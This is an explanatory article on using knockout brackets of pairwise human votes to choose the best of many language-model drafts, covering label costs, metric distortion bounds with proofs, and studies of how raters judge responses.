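# Knockout tournaments for choosing the best of many model responses with human raters

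## Choosing one response from many by pairwise votes

In a knockout tournament, such as those in tennis, competitors meet in pairs. The loser of each contest is eliminated, and the winners play each other until one remains. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use this format to choose one of the many answers a model can write to the same request. Human raters compare two answers at a time and pick the one they prefer, so they never have to rank or grade the whole set.

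Suppose a company's model has written 16 drafts of an answer to a question that many of its users ask, and the company wants to publish one. Its hundreds of thousands of users want different things, from a three-line answer to one that spells out every step. The company can pay users to read drafts and give opinions, but its budget limits how many opinions it can collect. The 16 drafts are the responses to choose from (papers on voting call them candidates), and the users whose preferences count are the raters.

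This problem arises most directly in best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps only the best. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a knockout for choosing that response, with a model as the judge. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a common way to make training data, in which developers sample several responses and pair the best with a rejected one as an example of what people prefer. Pairwise votes can also choose between whole systems. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, users of the public site type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for one, and the site bases its leaderboards on those votes. Arena's votes cover many prompts, whereas the company with 16 drafts has only one question to settle.

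### Why raters compare instead of scoring

An alternative is to show users one draft at a time and ask for a score, say from 0 to 100. A score can take about a hundred values, while a choice between two drafts gives a single bit of information, and anyone who has scores for all 16 drafts can sort them. But people score inconsistently. Two users who like a draft equally can differ in their scores, with one giving it 70 and the other 50, and the same user may grow stricter over an afternoon.

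In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. They randomly assigned the 100 people in each task either to score single items or to choose between two. They converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups. Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. The gap was wide for estimating distances between cities (17% errors when comparing, 46% when scoring) and narrow for judging advertising taglines (29% and 31%), which is probably the task closest to judging drafts. Taglines have no correct answer, so their error rates measure disagreement between subjects. Comparing was also faster. The median subject finished the tagline task in 251 seconds when comparing and 342 when scoring, perhaps partly because comparing required one answer per pair instead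 of one per item.

Professional judges show a similar but modest effect. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had translators assess machine translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For Chinese to English, alpha rose from 0.218 when translators marked errors in one translation at a time to 0.238 when they only chose the better one. For English to German, it rose only slightly, from 0.235 to 0.240. Marking errors side by side gave higher agreement, at 0.251 and 0.359 respectively. The researchers estimate that choosing the better translation costs about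 a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of models as judges, warns that a judge that compares responses is more likely to favour one because of its position or length. Such a judge may also give intransitive answers, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A vote between two responses also doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers the winner. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give the example of correcting a spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would vote for each improvement over the original, so the votes look identical. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that learns only from such votes can always find the model its developer would most prefer, because the votes don't show which improvements are worth a sacrifice elsewhere.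 They propose asking raters how much they would pay for the better response. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and their labelers reported that naming a sum took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing.

Their theorem concerns one developer's trade-offs across many prompts rather than many users' wishes on a single question, but the same information is missing in both cases. If the company asks its users to choose between drafts, their answers are easy to collect and perhaps slightly more consistent, but the company doesn't learn whether a user finds the losing draft almost as good as the winner or useless.

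### Running the bracket

The company shuffles its 16 drafts and pairs them off. Each pair is a match, which the more popular draft wins. The first eight matches leave eight drafts, which the company pairs again. The next two rounds leave four drafts and then two, and a final decides the winner. That makes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 matches in four rounds.

Each match eliminates one response, and all but one must be eliminated, so a bracket of m responses takes m − 1 matches. Each round at most halves the field, so the bracket takes log₂ m rounds, rounded up if that isn't a whole number.

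A more thorough alternative is a round-robin, in which every response meets every other. For m responses, that takes m(m − 1)/2 matches, or 120 for the 16 drafts. The difference grows quickly with the number of drafts, and 64 would need 63 matches in a knockout but 2,016 in a round-robin. A round-robin also gives a full win-loss record for every response, so *Reward Reasoning Model* uses a round-robin to rate all the responses and a knockout to find only the best.

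If a round starts with an odd number of responses, one of them advances without a match, which in sport is called a bye. *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021) illustrates the procedure with 14 responses, and the bye comes in the second round, when seven remain.

| Round | Matches, 16 drafts | Drafts left | Matches, 14 drafts | Byes | Drafts left |
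|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | | 13 | 1 | |

Tennis tournaments usually give all the byes in the first round. With 14 drafts, two would sit out that round and the other 12 would play six matches, leaving eight drafts for a full bracket. The total is again 13 matches in four rounds. If byes are instead given whenever a round has an odd number of drafts, the same draft could receive more than one. With 17 drafts, every round but the last has a bye, and a draft given all four would reach the final without playing anyone.

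Some designs other than brackets also use m − 1 comparisons. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a judge model compares the first two responses on a shuffled list, keeps the better one, compares it with the third, and so on to the end. With 16 responses, the 15 comparisons have to happen one after another, and either of the first two responses must win all 15 to be chosen. In a bracket, no response plays more than four matches, and the eight first-round matches can run at the same time.

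A knockout eliminates a response after one defeat, so a strong response may go out early after a difficult pairing. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which runs brackets of sampled solutions with models as judges, acknowledges this risk but reports that it is rarely a concern in practice. The same thing can happen with human raters, even if they all vote for the response they prefer, because the draft that would be best for the users as a whole can still lose a vote to one particular rival.

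### Matches and labels

Human raters decide each match. A label is one rater's answer to one pairwise question, for example that a user shown drafts 3 and 11 prefers draft 11. A match may rest on one label or on thousands, so the count of 15 matches can mislead as a measure of how many labels the tournament needs.

Anagnostides and colleagues count m − 1 comparisons, but each one is a majority vote of the entire population. If taken literally, the bracket of 16 drafts would need 15 × 200,000 = 3 million labels with 200,000 users. In *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, Ebadian, Halpern and Micha point out that a majority-vote comparison puts the same question to every voter and returns only the winner, without the margin. A draft that wins by 51% to 49% therefore advances just like one that wins by 99% to 1%. Their own model, motivated in part by the training of language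 models on human preferences, sends each query to a single person.

Real projects use far smaller panels. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used at least three raters for each pair of reports. Each rater had to choose one report, with no ties allowed, and the majority decided. At three labels a match, the company's bracket would need 45 labels and a round-robin 360. If the company has money for 600 labels, it can collect 40 for each match of a bracket or 5 for each match of a round-robin, so the bracket can make each match result more trustworthy.

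It also matters what raters think they are being asked. The 16 raters in that project went through a calibration step so that they would understand its four criteria in the same way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead told its 3,603 raters, in five countries, to rely solely on their own opinions and preferences. They made a median of 67 comparisons each. The voting theory assumes this second kind of label, where each rater reports a personal preference and the differences between raters are part of what the company wants to know.

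### Cost and distortion

To say how good the winning draft is, the theory needs a measure of what users lose if the company publishes the wrong one. It represents raters and responses as points in a space, and the distance between a rater and a response measures that rater's dissatisfaction with it. Each rater prefers the nearer of two responses. The space can have any number of dimensions, as long as distances are the same in both directions and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Distance may not represent the quality of a response well, but that is a separate question.

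The cost of a response $x$ is its total distance from all $n$ raters:

$$\text{cost}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d(i, x)$$

The best response is the one with the lowest cost. The company could find it by adding up the distances, but it knows only which response won each match, and many different arrangements of raters and responses could produce the same results. The distortion of a selection method is the largest possible ratio of the chosen response's cost to the lowest cost available, over all possible results and all the arrangements that fit them. A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best response. With a distortion of 3, the users' total dissatisfaction is at most three times what it needed to be.

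An example with two responses shows where the loss comes from. Responses a and b are at distance 1 from each other, and there are 1,000 raters. Half of the raters are at b, so b suits them perfectly. The other half are midway between the two responses, at distance ½ from each.

- The cost of b is 500 × 0 + 500 × ½ = 250.
- The cost of a is 500 × 1 + 500 × ½ = 750.

When the raters vote, the 500 at b choose b. The 500 in the middle have no preference, so they could all choose a. The vote would then be tied, and if the tie-break went to a, the company would publish a response that is, on average, three times as far from what its users want as b is.

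The example doesn't depend on exact indifference or a tie. If the middle group moves slightly towards a, so that each rater in it prefers a, the ratio drops just below 3. If a share p of the raters stand at the midpoint and vote for a, while the rest stand at b, the ratio is (1 − p/2) ÷ (p/2), or 2/p − 1. A larger majority for a leaves less room for a bad choice, since the ratio falls from 2.99 at 50.1% to 2.33 at 60% and 1.67 at 75%.

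A cleverer rule for reading the votes would not help either. The same 500–500 result also fits the mirror image, in which half the raters stand at a and half in the middle, so that b's total distance from the raters is three times a's. Any fixed rule has to pick one of the two responses, and whichever it picks, some arrangement of raters makes that the wrong choice. A vote is recorded the same way whether the rater cares a great deal or hardly at all, which is the loss of information that Whitfill and Slocum object to.

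Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006, in a paper on voting among software agents. They measured how much voters benefit from an outcome, rather than a distance, and placed few limits on how those benefits could vary. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) recounts the discouraging result that the Borda rule, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, has no finite bound on its distortion.

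The version with distances came in 2015, in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* by Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl. They used the two-response example to prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. Assuming distances also let them prove that Copeland's rule, which picks the response with the most match wins, never exceeds a ratio of 5, however many responses there are. Copeland's rule needs the full round-robin, which is 120 matches for the company. Anagnostides and colleagues found that a bracket, which would take the company only 15 matches, still gives a bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses.

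They also proved that no method with fewer than m − 1 matches can guarantee a bounded distortion. Suppose that all the company's users stand almost exactly at one draft and very far from the other 15. Each match can rule out only its loser, so after 14 matches at least two drafts remain unbeaten, and the results are consistent with either being the one everybody wants. If the company chooses the wrong one, the ratio of costs can be arbitrarily large.

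## Why a bracket of correct majority votes stays within a logarithmic factor

With fewer than 15 matches, the company cannot rule out an arbitrarily bad choice among its 16 drafts. With exactly 15, a bracket already gives a guarantee. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that if a majority of all raters decides every match, the winner of a bracket of m responses satisfies

$$\text{cost}(\text{winner}) \le \left(2\lceil \log_2 m\rceil + 1\right)\cdot \text{cost}(\text{best})$$

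The marks around the logarithm mean rounding up to a whole number. The result holds however the responses are paired and however ties are broken. For 16 drafts the logarithm is 4, so the users' total dissatisfaction with the winner is at most nine times their total dissatisfaction with the best draft.

| Responses | Matches | Rounds | Distortion at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 9 |
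| 64 | 63 | 6 | 13 |
| 256 | 255 | 8 | 17 |

Doubling the number of responses adds one round and raises the bound by 2. The theorem assumes that the company learns the true majority in every match, although in practice it would have to estimate it from a sample of users.

### From any loser back to the winner

Every response in a bracket except the winner loses exactly once. Starting from any losing response, we can trace the response that beat it, then the one that beat that response, and so on until we reach the winner. Each step moves to a later round, and a bracket of 16 responses has only four rounds, so we reach the winner in at most four steps.

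For example, suppose draft 3 lost to draft 11 in the first round, 11 lost to 6 in the second, 6 lost to 14 in the third, and 14 lost the final to 9. From the winner down, these results form the chain 9, 14, 6, 11, 3, in which each draft beat the next. With m responses in the bracket, a chain has at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ wins, so it has at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 responses. Byes don't change this, because each win in the chain still comes from a different round.

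Most chains are shorter than the limit. Of the 15 losing drafts, four lost to the winner, six lost to one of those four, four are three wins away from the winner, and only one is four wins away. The company doesn't know where in the bracket the best draft is, so the theorem has to allow for the longest chain.

### What a chain of wins can cost

The rest of the proof comes from Kempe (2019), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*. Take a chain of ℓ responses, $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_\ell$, and suppose that at least half of the raters prefer each response to the next. Kempe's lemma states that

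$$\text{cost}(x_1) \le (2\ell - 1)\cdot \text{cost}(x_\ell)$$

The longest chain in a bracket has ℓ = ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 responses, which turns 2ℓ − 1 into 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1.

Kempe treats the search for the worst arrangement of raters as a linear program, an optimisation problem whose goal and constraints are all linear. Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, and any solution to the dual limits how bad the worst case can be. Kempe constructs such a solution as a flow from rater to rater. When every match has a simple majority, the same idea gives a short proof that uses only the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

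Call the last response b. For each i from 1 to ℓ − 1, let $H_i$ be a group of exactly half the raters, all of whom prefer $x_i$ to $x_{i+1}$. (If the number of raters is odd, count each rater twice.) Let $T_i$ be the total distance between the raters in $H_i$ and $x_i$.

The proof repeatedly replaces one rater with another. One way to get from rater u to a response x is to go to b, then to rater v, and then to x. Therefore

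$$d(u,x) \le d(u,b) + d(b,v) + d(v,x)$$

So v's distance from x can stand in for u's if we add both raters' distances from b. If we replace many raters at once and no rater takes part in more than one replacement, these added distances total at most cost(b), because cost(b) includes every rater's distance from b.

Now move one step down the chain. The raters in $H_i$ are at least as close to $x_i$ as to $x_{i+1}$, so $T_i$ is no greater than their total distance from $x_{i+1}$. Some of them may also belong to $H_{i+1}$, and they stay. Replace the others with the members of $H_{i+1}$ who are not in $H_i$. There are equally many of each, because both groups contain half the raters. This gives

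$$T_i \le T_{i+1} + \text{cost}(b)$$

At the bottom of the chain, the raters in $H_{\ell-1}$ prefer $x_{\ell-1}$ to b, so $T_{\ell-1}$ is at most their total distance from b, which is at most cost(b). Adding the ℓ − 2 steps and this last term gives $T_1 \le (\ell-1)\cdot\text{cost}(b)$.

$T_1$ covers only half of the raters. Replacing the other half with $H_1$ shows that their total distance from $x_1$ is at most $T_1 + \text{cost}(b)$. Together,

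$$\text{cost}(x_1) \le 2T_1 + \text{cost}(b) \le (2\ell-1)\cdot\text{cost}(b)$$

### Why the losses add up instead of multiplying

In a single majority vote, the winner's total distance from the raters is at most three times the loser's. Applying that limit to each match in turn gives a much weaker bound, since four wins would allow a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. Kempe's companion paper, *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019), describes this multiplication and cites the chain lemma as the way to avoid its exponential growth.

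Multiplying the worst-case factors for each match gives too loose a bound, because the matches in a chain can't all be as misleading as the worst possible single match. That would require the same raters to be in different places. For $x_1$ to beat $x_2$ and still be three times as far from the raters on average, half of the raters must be exactly at $x_2$. For $x_2$ to beat $x_3$ and still be three times as far from them on average, half must be at $x_3$ and the other half midway between $x_2$ and $x_3$, which leaves nobody at $x_2$.

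In the proof, the amount added by replacing raters always depends on their distances from the best response, however bad the responses higher up the chain are. Each extra win therefore adds at most 2 × cost(b).

### An arrangement that reaches the bound

Anagnostides and colleagues show that the bound of 9 for 16 drafts cannot be lowered, using raters and responses on a line. Half of the raters are at 0 and half are at 1, and five drafts, A to E, are at 0, 2, −2, 4 and −4. The last column of the table is the sum of each draft's distances from one rater in each group.

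| Draft | Position | Distance from a rater at 0 | Distance from a rater at 1 | Cost per pair of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | −2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| E | −4 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

When B meets A, the raters at 0 vote for A. The raters at 1 are equally far from both drafts, so they may all vote for B. That makes a tie, and the tie-break can favour B. When C meets B, the raters at 1 vote for B, while those at 0 are indifferent and may vote for C. The same can happen when D meets C and when E meets D, so the worse draft can advance in every match.

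The other 11 drafts fill the bracket and are so far away that they lose to any of these five. A plays B in the first round. C starts in the match next to theirs and meets B in the second round. D comes from the neighbouring group of four and meets C in the third round. E comes from the other half of the bracket and meets D in the final. Before these meetings, C, D and E play only the distant drafts. E wins the tournament, although its cost is nine times that of A.

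The example doesn't depend on ties. With 500 raters at 0, 500 at 1, and one more off the line at distance 4 from all five drafts, we can shift the drafts very slightly so that the indifferent raters, including this one, faintly prefer the later draft in each match. E then wins the tournament through four majorities of 501 to 500. The raters' total distance is about 500 × 9 + 4 = 4,504 from E and about 500 × 1 + 4 = 504 from A, a ratio of 8.94. With more raters, the ratio approaches 9.

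Whether E wins depends on the draw, however. A can lose only to B, B only to C, C only to A or D, and D only to A, B or E. For E to win, the four upsets must therefore happen in this order, one in each round. In a random draw, the chance that B is paired with A is 1/15. C must then be in one of 2 of the remaining 14 places, D in one of 4 of the remaining 13, and E in one of 8 of the remaining 12. The product of these chances is about 1 in 512. Shuffling the drafts makes this outcome rare, but it doesn't change the theorem's bound, which covers every draw.

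### Cycles in the majority's preferences

In the version with 1,001 raters, A would beat E by 1,000 votes to 1 if the two met. The majority's preferences form a cycle, in which E beats D, D beats C, C beats B, B beats A, and A beats E. Each rater is consistent, since each ranks the drafts by distance, but different groups of raters form the majorities.

The proof holds despite such cycles because it uses the results along one chain and doesn't depend on a draft at the top of the chain beating one further down. Even in this extreme case, where almost everyone prefers the best draft to the winner, the winner's cost stays within the factor of 9.

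A draft that would beat every other draft in a majority vote wins the bracket whatever the draw. It either is the best draft or beats the best draft directly, so by Kempe's lemma with ℓ = 2, its cost is at most three times the lowest available.

### Wider and narrower majorities

Kempe's lemma also covers other majorities. The true share of a response in a match is the fraction of the whole population that is closer to it than to its opponent. If each response in a chain has a true share of at least p against the next, the first costs at most

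- ℓ/p − 1 times as much as the last if ℓ is even,
- (ℓ − 1)/p + 1 times as much if ℓ is odd.

Both formulas give 2ℓ − 1 when p is one half. With 16 drafts, the longest chain has five responses, so the bound is 4/p + 1. This is 9 when p is one half, 7.67 if every winner has a true share of at least 60%, and 6.33 if every winner has at least 75%.

When majorities are very large, counting the dissenters gives a better limit than the chain formula. If every match in a chain of four wins has a true share of at least 90%, at most 10% of the raters disagree with each result, and at most 40% disagree with one or more of the four. The remaining raters, at least 60%, prefer each draft in the chain to the next, and so prefer the first to the last. The formula for a single match, 2/p − 1, then limits the ratio to 2.33, whereas the chain formula gives 5.44. A company that records the margins of its matches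 may therefore be able to prove a much lower limit for its winner than the general factor of 9. Kempe uses the same counting method to analyse other voting rules.

The formulas also hold when p is below one half, which happens when the less popular response wins a match. If p is 40% throughout, the bound for 16 drafts is 11. Kempe's most general version allows a different share in each match. In a chain of four wins, if one winner's true share is only 40% and the others have at least half, the bound is at most 10. The guarantee therefore still holds after one wrong result, though in a weaker form, provided that a sizeable minority prefers the response that advanced.

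### The shape of the tournament

The low bound depends on the balance of the bracket as well as the number of matches. A company could instead use its 15 matches to pit the current champion against one new challenger at a time, with the winner staying on. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses a judge model in this way. Each draft still loses at most once, but a chain can now run through all 16 drafts, so Kempe's lemma gives only the weaker bound of 2 × 16 − 1 = 31.

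The line example shows that this can happen. The sequence of positions continues 0, 2, −2, 4, −4, 6, −6 and so on, until there are 16 drafts, the last of them at 16. The draft at 0 starts as champion, and the others challenge in order. Each challenger ties with the current champion and can win on the tie-break, so the draft at 16 can win overall. It is 16 away from the raters at 0 and 15 away from those at 1, a total distance of 31 per pair of raters, compared with 1 for the draft at 0. With 256 drafts, the factor can reach 511, compared with 17 for a bracket.

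No knockout with a schedule fixed in advance can improve on the balanced bracket's bound. If every draft could win the title with three victories, the bracket could hold at most eight drafts, so with 16, at least one draft must need four or more. Suppose this draft is the best one and loses its first match, and each draft that advances along its route then loses the next match. This gives a chain of at least four wins from the champion down to the best draft, and the line example can again make the champion's cost nine times the lowest.

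### Fewer matches

One match fewer would remove the guarantee, because at least two drafts would remain unbeaten and either could be the one that all the users want. Choosing between them at random doesn't help. At least one of them has no more than an even chance of publication, and the users may all be K times as far from every other draft as from that one. The average ratio is then at least K/2, and K can be arbitrarily large. Anagnostides and colleagues note that choosing the matches at random doesn't help either.

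### What more matches would buy

A full round-robin of 120 matches lowers the bound for the company's drafts from 9 to 5 if the draft with the most wins is chosen, as in Copeland's rule. Call that draft w, and suppose it lost to some draft x. If x had also beaten every draft that w beat, x would have more wins than w. So w must have beaten some draft y that beat x. Every other draft is therefore at most two wins away from w, and a chain of three responses gives a bound of 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

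Graph theorists call a competitor a king if, for every other competitor, it beat either that competitor or someone who did. The mathematician H. G. Landau studied kings in the 1950s, in work on pecking orders among chickens. Finding the draft with the most wins takes on the order of $m^2$ matches, according to *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2026). Any king has the same guarantee of 5 and takes fewer matches to find. Ismaili Alaoui, Lachish and Mande (2026), in *A King for Almost Everyone*, report that the best known method without randomness takes on the order of $m^{3/2}$ matches, and that any such method needs at least on the order of $m^{4/3}$.

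*On the communication complexity of finding a king in a tournament* (2024) proves that, with randomness, the number of matches grows only in proportion to m. A simple procedure achieves this by drawing one of the remaining drafts at random, playing it against all the others that remain, and keeping only the drafts that beat it. These steps repeat until no draft beats the one just drawn, and that draft wins.

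The winner is always a king. It beat every draft drawn before it, because losing to any of them would have eliminated it. Each discarded draft was either one of those or lost to one of them, so the winner either beat it or beat a draft that beat it. The winner also beat any drafts left at the end.

The procedure also needs few matches on average. When N drafts remain, there are N(N − 1)/2 possible matches, each with one loser, so a draft loses to (N − 1)/2 others on average. The drawn draft plays the other N − 1, and those that beat it stay in, so the expected number left is half the number of matches just played. The next stage needs fewer matches than there are drafts left, so with 16 drafts the expected total is less than 15 + 7.5 + 3.75 + …, or 30 matches.

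The company can thus lower its worst-case factor from 9 to 5 by running about twice as many matches as a bracket. However, it can't know the number of matches in advance, and with very bad luck it could need all 120. With four drafts it has no reason to switch, because a bracket already guarantees a factor of 5.

Improving the guarantee further requires knowing more than which response wins each match. Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*, note that 5 is the best possible guarantee for a deterministic rule that knows only the winner of each pair. They prove that if the rule also knows the share of votes in every pair, the best guarantee lies between 3.1128 and 3.9312. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, narrow this range to between 3.1828 and 3.8284. Their upper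 limit holds for any number of responses, and their lower limit comes from an example with 17 responses.

If every rater ranks all the responses, the guaranteed factor falls to 3, as Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020). No deterministic rule can do better, because 3 is already the limit with two responses.

| What the company learns about its 16 drafts | Matches | Distortion at most |
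|---|---|---|
| Winners of the matches in a bracket | 15 | 9 |
| Winners of the matches in the random procedure | fewer than 30 on average | 5 |
| Winner of every possible match | 120 | 5 |
| Share of votes in every possible match | 120 | 3.8284 |
| Every user's full ranking | – | 3 |

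## What it means to treat response quality as distance

The factor of 9 for 16 drafts is a fact about points in a space. The company wants to conclude something more practical, that a bracket will find its users a good answer. Four assumptions connect the two:

- Each user's dissatisfaction with a draft behaves like a distance, in one space that all the users share.
- The company's goal is a low total of these distances.
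- Users prefer the drafts that serve them best.
- A draft is good enough if its cost is within a known multiple of the best draft's cost.

### One space for all raters

Treating quality as distance excludes some combinations of tastes, even though the company never sees where its users stand in the space. If one user is close to two drafts, the drafts must be close to each other, so no other user can be close to one and far from the other. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) count this restriction as a drawback of working with distances.

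Suppose 510 of 1,000 users care only about length and 490 only about accuracy. Draft A is short and wrong, and draft B is correct but one line longer. On a scale of dissatisfaction from 0 to 100, the first group puts A at 0 and B at 1, and the second puts A at 100 and B at 0. A wins by 510 votes to 490, but its total dissatisfaction is 49,000, about 96 times B's 510, and that ratio grows without limit as the extra line matters less. These scores can't be distances. If they were, the first group's scores would place A and B within 1 of each other, so the second group, at distance 0 from B, could be at most 1 away from A, not 100.

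Choosing B instead wouldn't help, because the same votes also fit the opposite case. So without distances, as in Procaccia and Rosenschein's original framework, votes can't limit the ratio unless something else restricts what raters may want. Ebadian and colleagues note that even a full ranking from every rater would not be enough.

They also defend the use of distances in preference training. A rater judges a model's outputs by some reward function of their features. If that function is concave, meaning its slope never increases along any straight line, it is natural to suppose that the rater has an ideal point and prefers outputs closer to it. This assumption fits the company's users well as long as they differ mainly in how much detail they want, from a three-line answer to one that shows every step.

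However, concavity doesn't give raters a common measure of distance. A user who cares only about length can have a concave reward that falls steadily on either side of the ideal length. That user meets Ebadian and colleagues' condition but still violates the triangle inequality in the example above. The theorem also requires raters to weigh the features in roughly similar ways.

There is some evidence that people don't all care about the same features. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value in more than a quarter. Some people wanted a human-like model and others rejected one, which is easy to represent as two ends of a line. Differences in which features matter at all are harder to represent as distance. But the descriptions averaged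 40 words and probably record what came to mind first, so people who left out truthfulness may still mind a wrong answer.

Small departures from the assumption weaken the guarantee by a limited amount. Suppose users vote by distance, but each user's real dissatisfaction with a draft is between one and K times the distance. With 16 drafts, the winner's total distance is at most 9 times the lowest total distance, so its total dissatisfaction is at most 9K times the lowest total distance. Since dissatisfaction is never less than distance, this is at most 9K times the lowest total dissatisfaction. If some users feel the same distance twice as strongly as others, the factor rises from 9 to 18.

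Rescaling can't repair large departures from the distance conditions. Adding 50 to every number on the 0–100 scale leaves the votes unchanged, and the new numbers, from 50 to 150, can always serve as distances. A detour from a user to a draft through another draft and another user has at least three steps of at least 50 each, so it is never shorter than the direct distance, which is at most 150. But the guarantee then applies to the inflated totals. Even a perfect draft now averages 50, so a guarantee with a factor of 3 or more allows an average of at least 150, which no draft can exceed.

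### Adding up over all raters

Suppose that distances describe the users well and the drafts and users differ only in their level of detail. Draft P is at 0 and draft Q is at 4. Of 1,000 users, 900 are at 1 and 100 are at 7.

| Draft | Distance for the 900 | Distance for the 100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 7 | 1,600 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 3,000 |

P wins the vote by 900 to 100 and has the lower total distance, so the bracket chose correctly by the theorem's standard. But P suits 90% of the users and badly fails the other 10%, and a company that wanted to protect its worst-off users would publish Q. The right choice depends on what a distance of 7 represents. Minimizing the total seems reasonable if 7 means an answer that is too brief for experts. But if it means instructions that are dangerous for people with a certain illness, few would accept that danger for the convenience of the other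 900 users.

The theorem gives a small group very little protection. The group's total distance from the winner can't exceed everyone's total, so the average distance for a tenth of the users is at most 10 × 9 = 90 times the overall average for the best draft. There is no limit on how many times farther the group can be from the winner than from its own favourite. If the 100 users stood exactly at Q, their distance from it would be zero, and P would still win.

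Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, found the same gap in guarantees for training methods and closed it by serving different responses to different groups. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best attainable average rating was 1.08 times what their method achieved, compared with 1.28 times for a method that treated everyone alike. The company could similarly run one bracket among beginners and another among experts, if it can tell them apart and is willing to publish two answers. When groups overlap, separate contests can give the same user two different winners, a problem that Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm addresses.

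### Preference and correctness

Users may also prefer a persuasive draft that is false. Suppose every user, while reading, feels a distance of 1 from the false draft and 2 from a correct but duller one. The false draft wins unanimously and is the best draft by those distances. If acting on it later does each user 20 units of harm, they would have been far better off with the correct draft, but this can't be inferred from the votes. The theorem's guarantee covers what users want when they vote, which may not be what they would want if they knew the facts.

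How often people prefer wrong answers seems to depend on whether they can spot the errors. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) examined 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two answers to a medical question and also rated both. The clinicians chose the answer they had rated less accurate only 2.1% of the time. In 39.0% of comparisons, they rated the chosen answer no more accurate than the other, mostly because they rated the two equally. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. So experts rarely vote against their own judgment of the facts, but other qualities often decide the vote. The ratings can't show how often the clinicians overlooked an error.

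In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied people who could not easily check a chatbot's answers. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When participants were not told the correct answers, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they got feedback after each question, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right one 67%. These participants were taking advice rather than comparing two drafts, but raters in a bracket usually get no feedback either. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from a chatbot, lay users often recognised inaccurate advice but sometimes missed it.

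Votes on cited sources fit this pattern. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found that users of search chatbots favoured responses with more citations that supported their claims, but favoured irrelevant citations almost as much (coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273). But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that raters of research answers penalised responses whose citations didn't match their own reference lists. Readers can see this mismatch on the page, but they have to open a source to find out that it's irrelevant. Researchers at *SciArena* (2025), a site for comparing answers about scientific literature, reviewed 133 of its users' votes and judged 9% to be wrong.

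Raters may also reward a response for agreeing with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked at conversations in which the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. The more agreeable response's share of votes was 23.4 percentage points higher than the less agreeable one's in Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, but 2.3 points lower in Community Alignment, a dataset from paid raters in five countries. They suggest that how a project recruits and instructs its raters affects what it measures.

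Some votes may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labels range from stable preferences to answers people make up on the spot. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train models on such labels.) The company can at least have experts remove drafts with factual errors before the bracket starts, so its users vote on matters they can judge.

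### A multiple of the best available cost

How useful a factor of 9 is depends on how good the best draft is. On the 0–100 scale of dissatisfaction, if the best of the 16 drafts averages 2, the winner averages at most 18, which most companies would accept. If the best averages 12, the limit is 108, which is above the scale's maximum. The guarantee is informative only if the best draft's average is below 100/9, or about 11.

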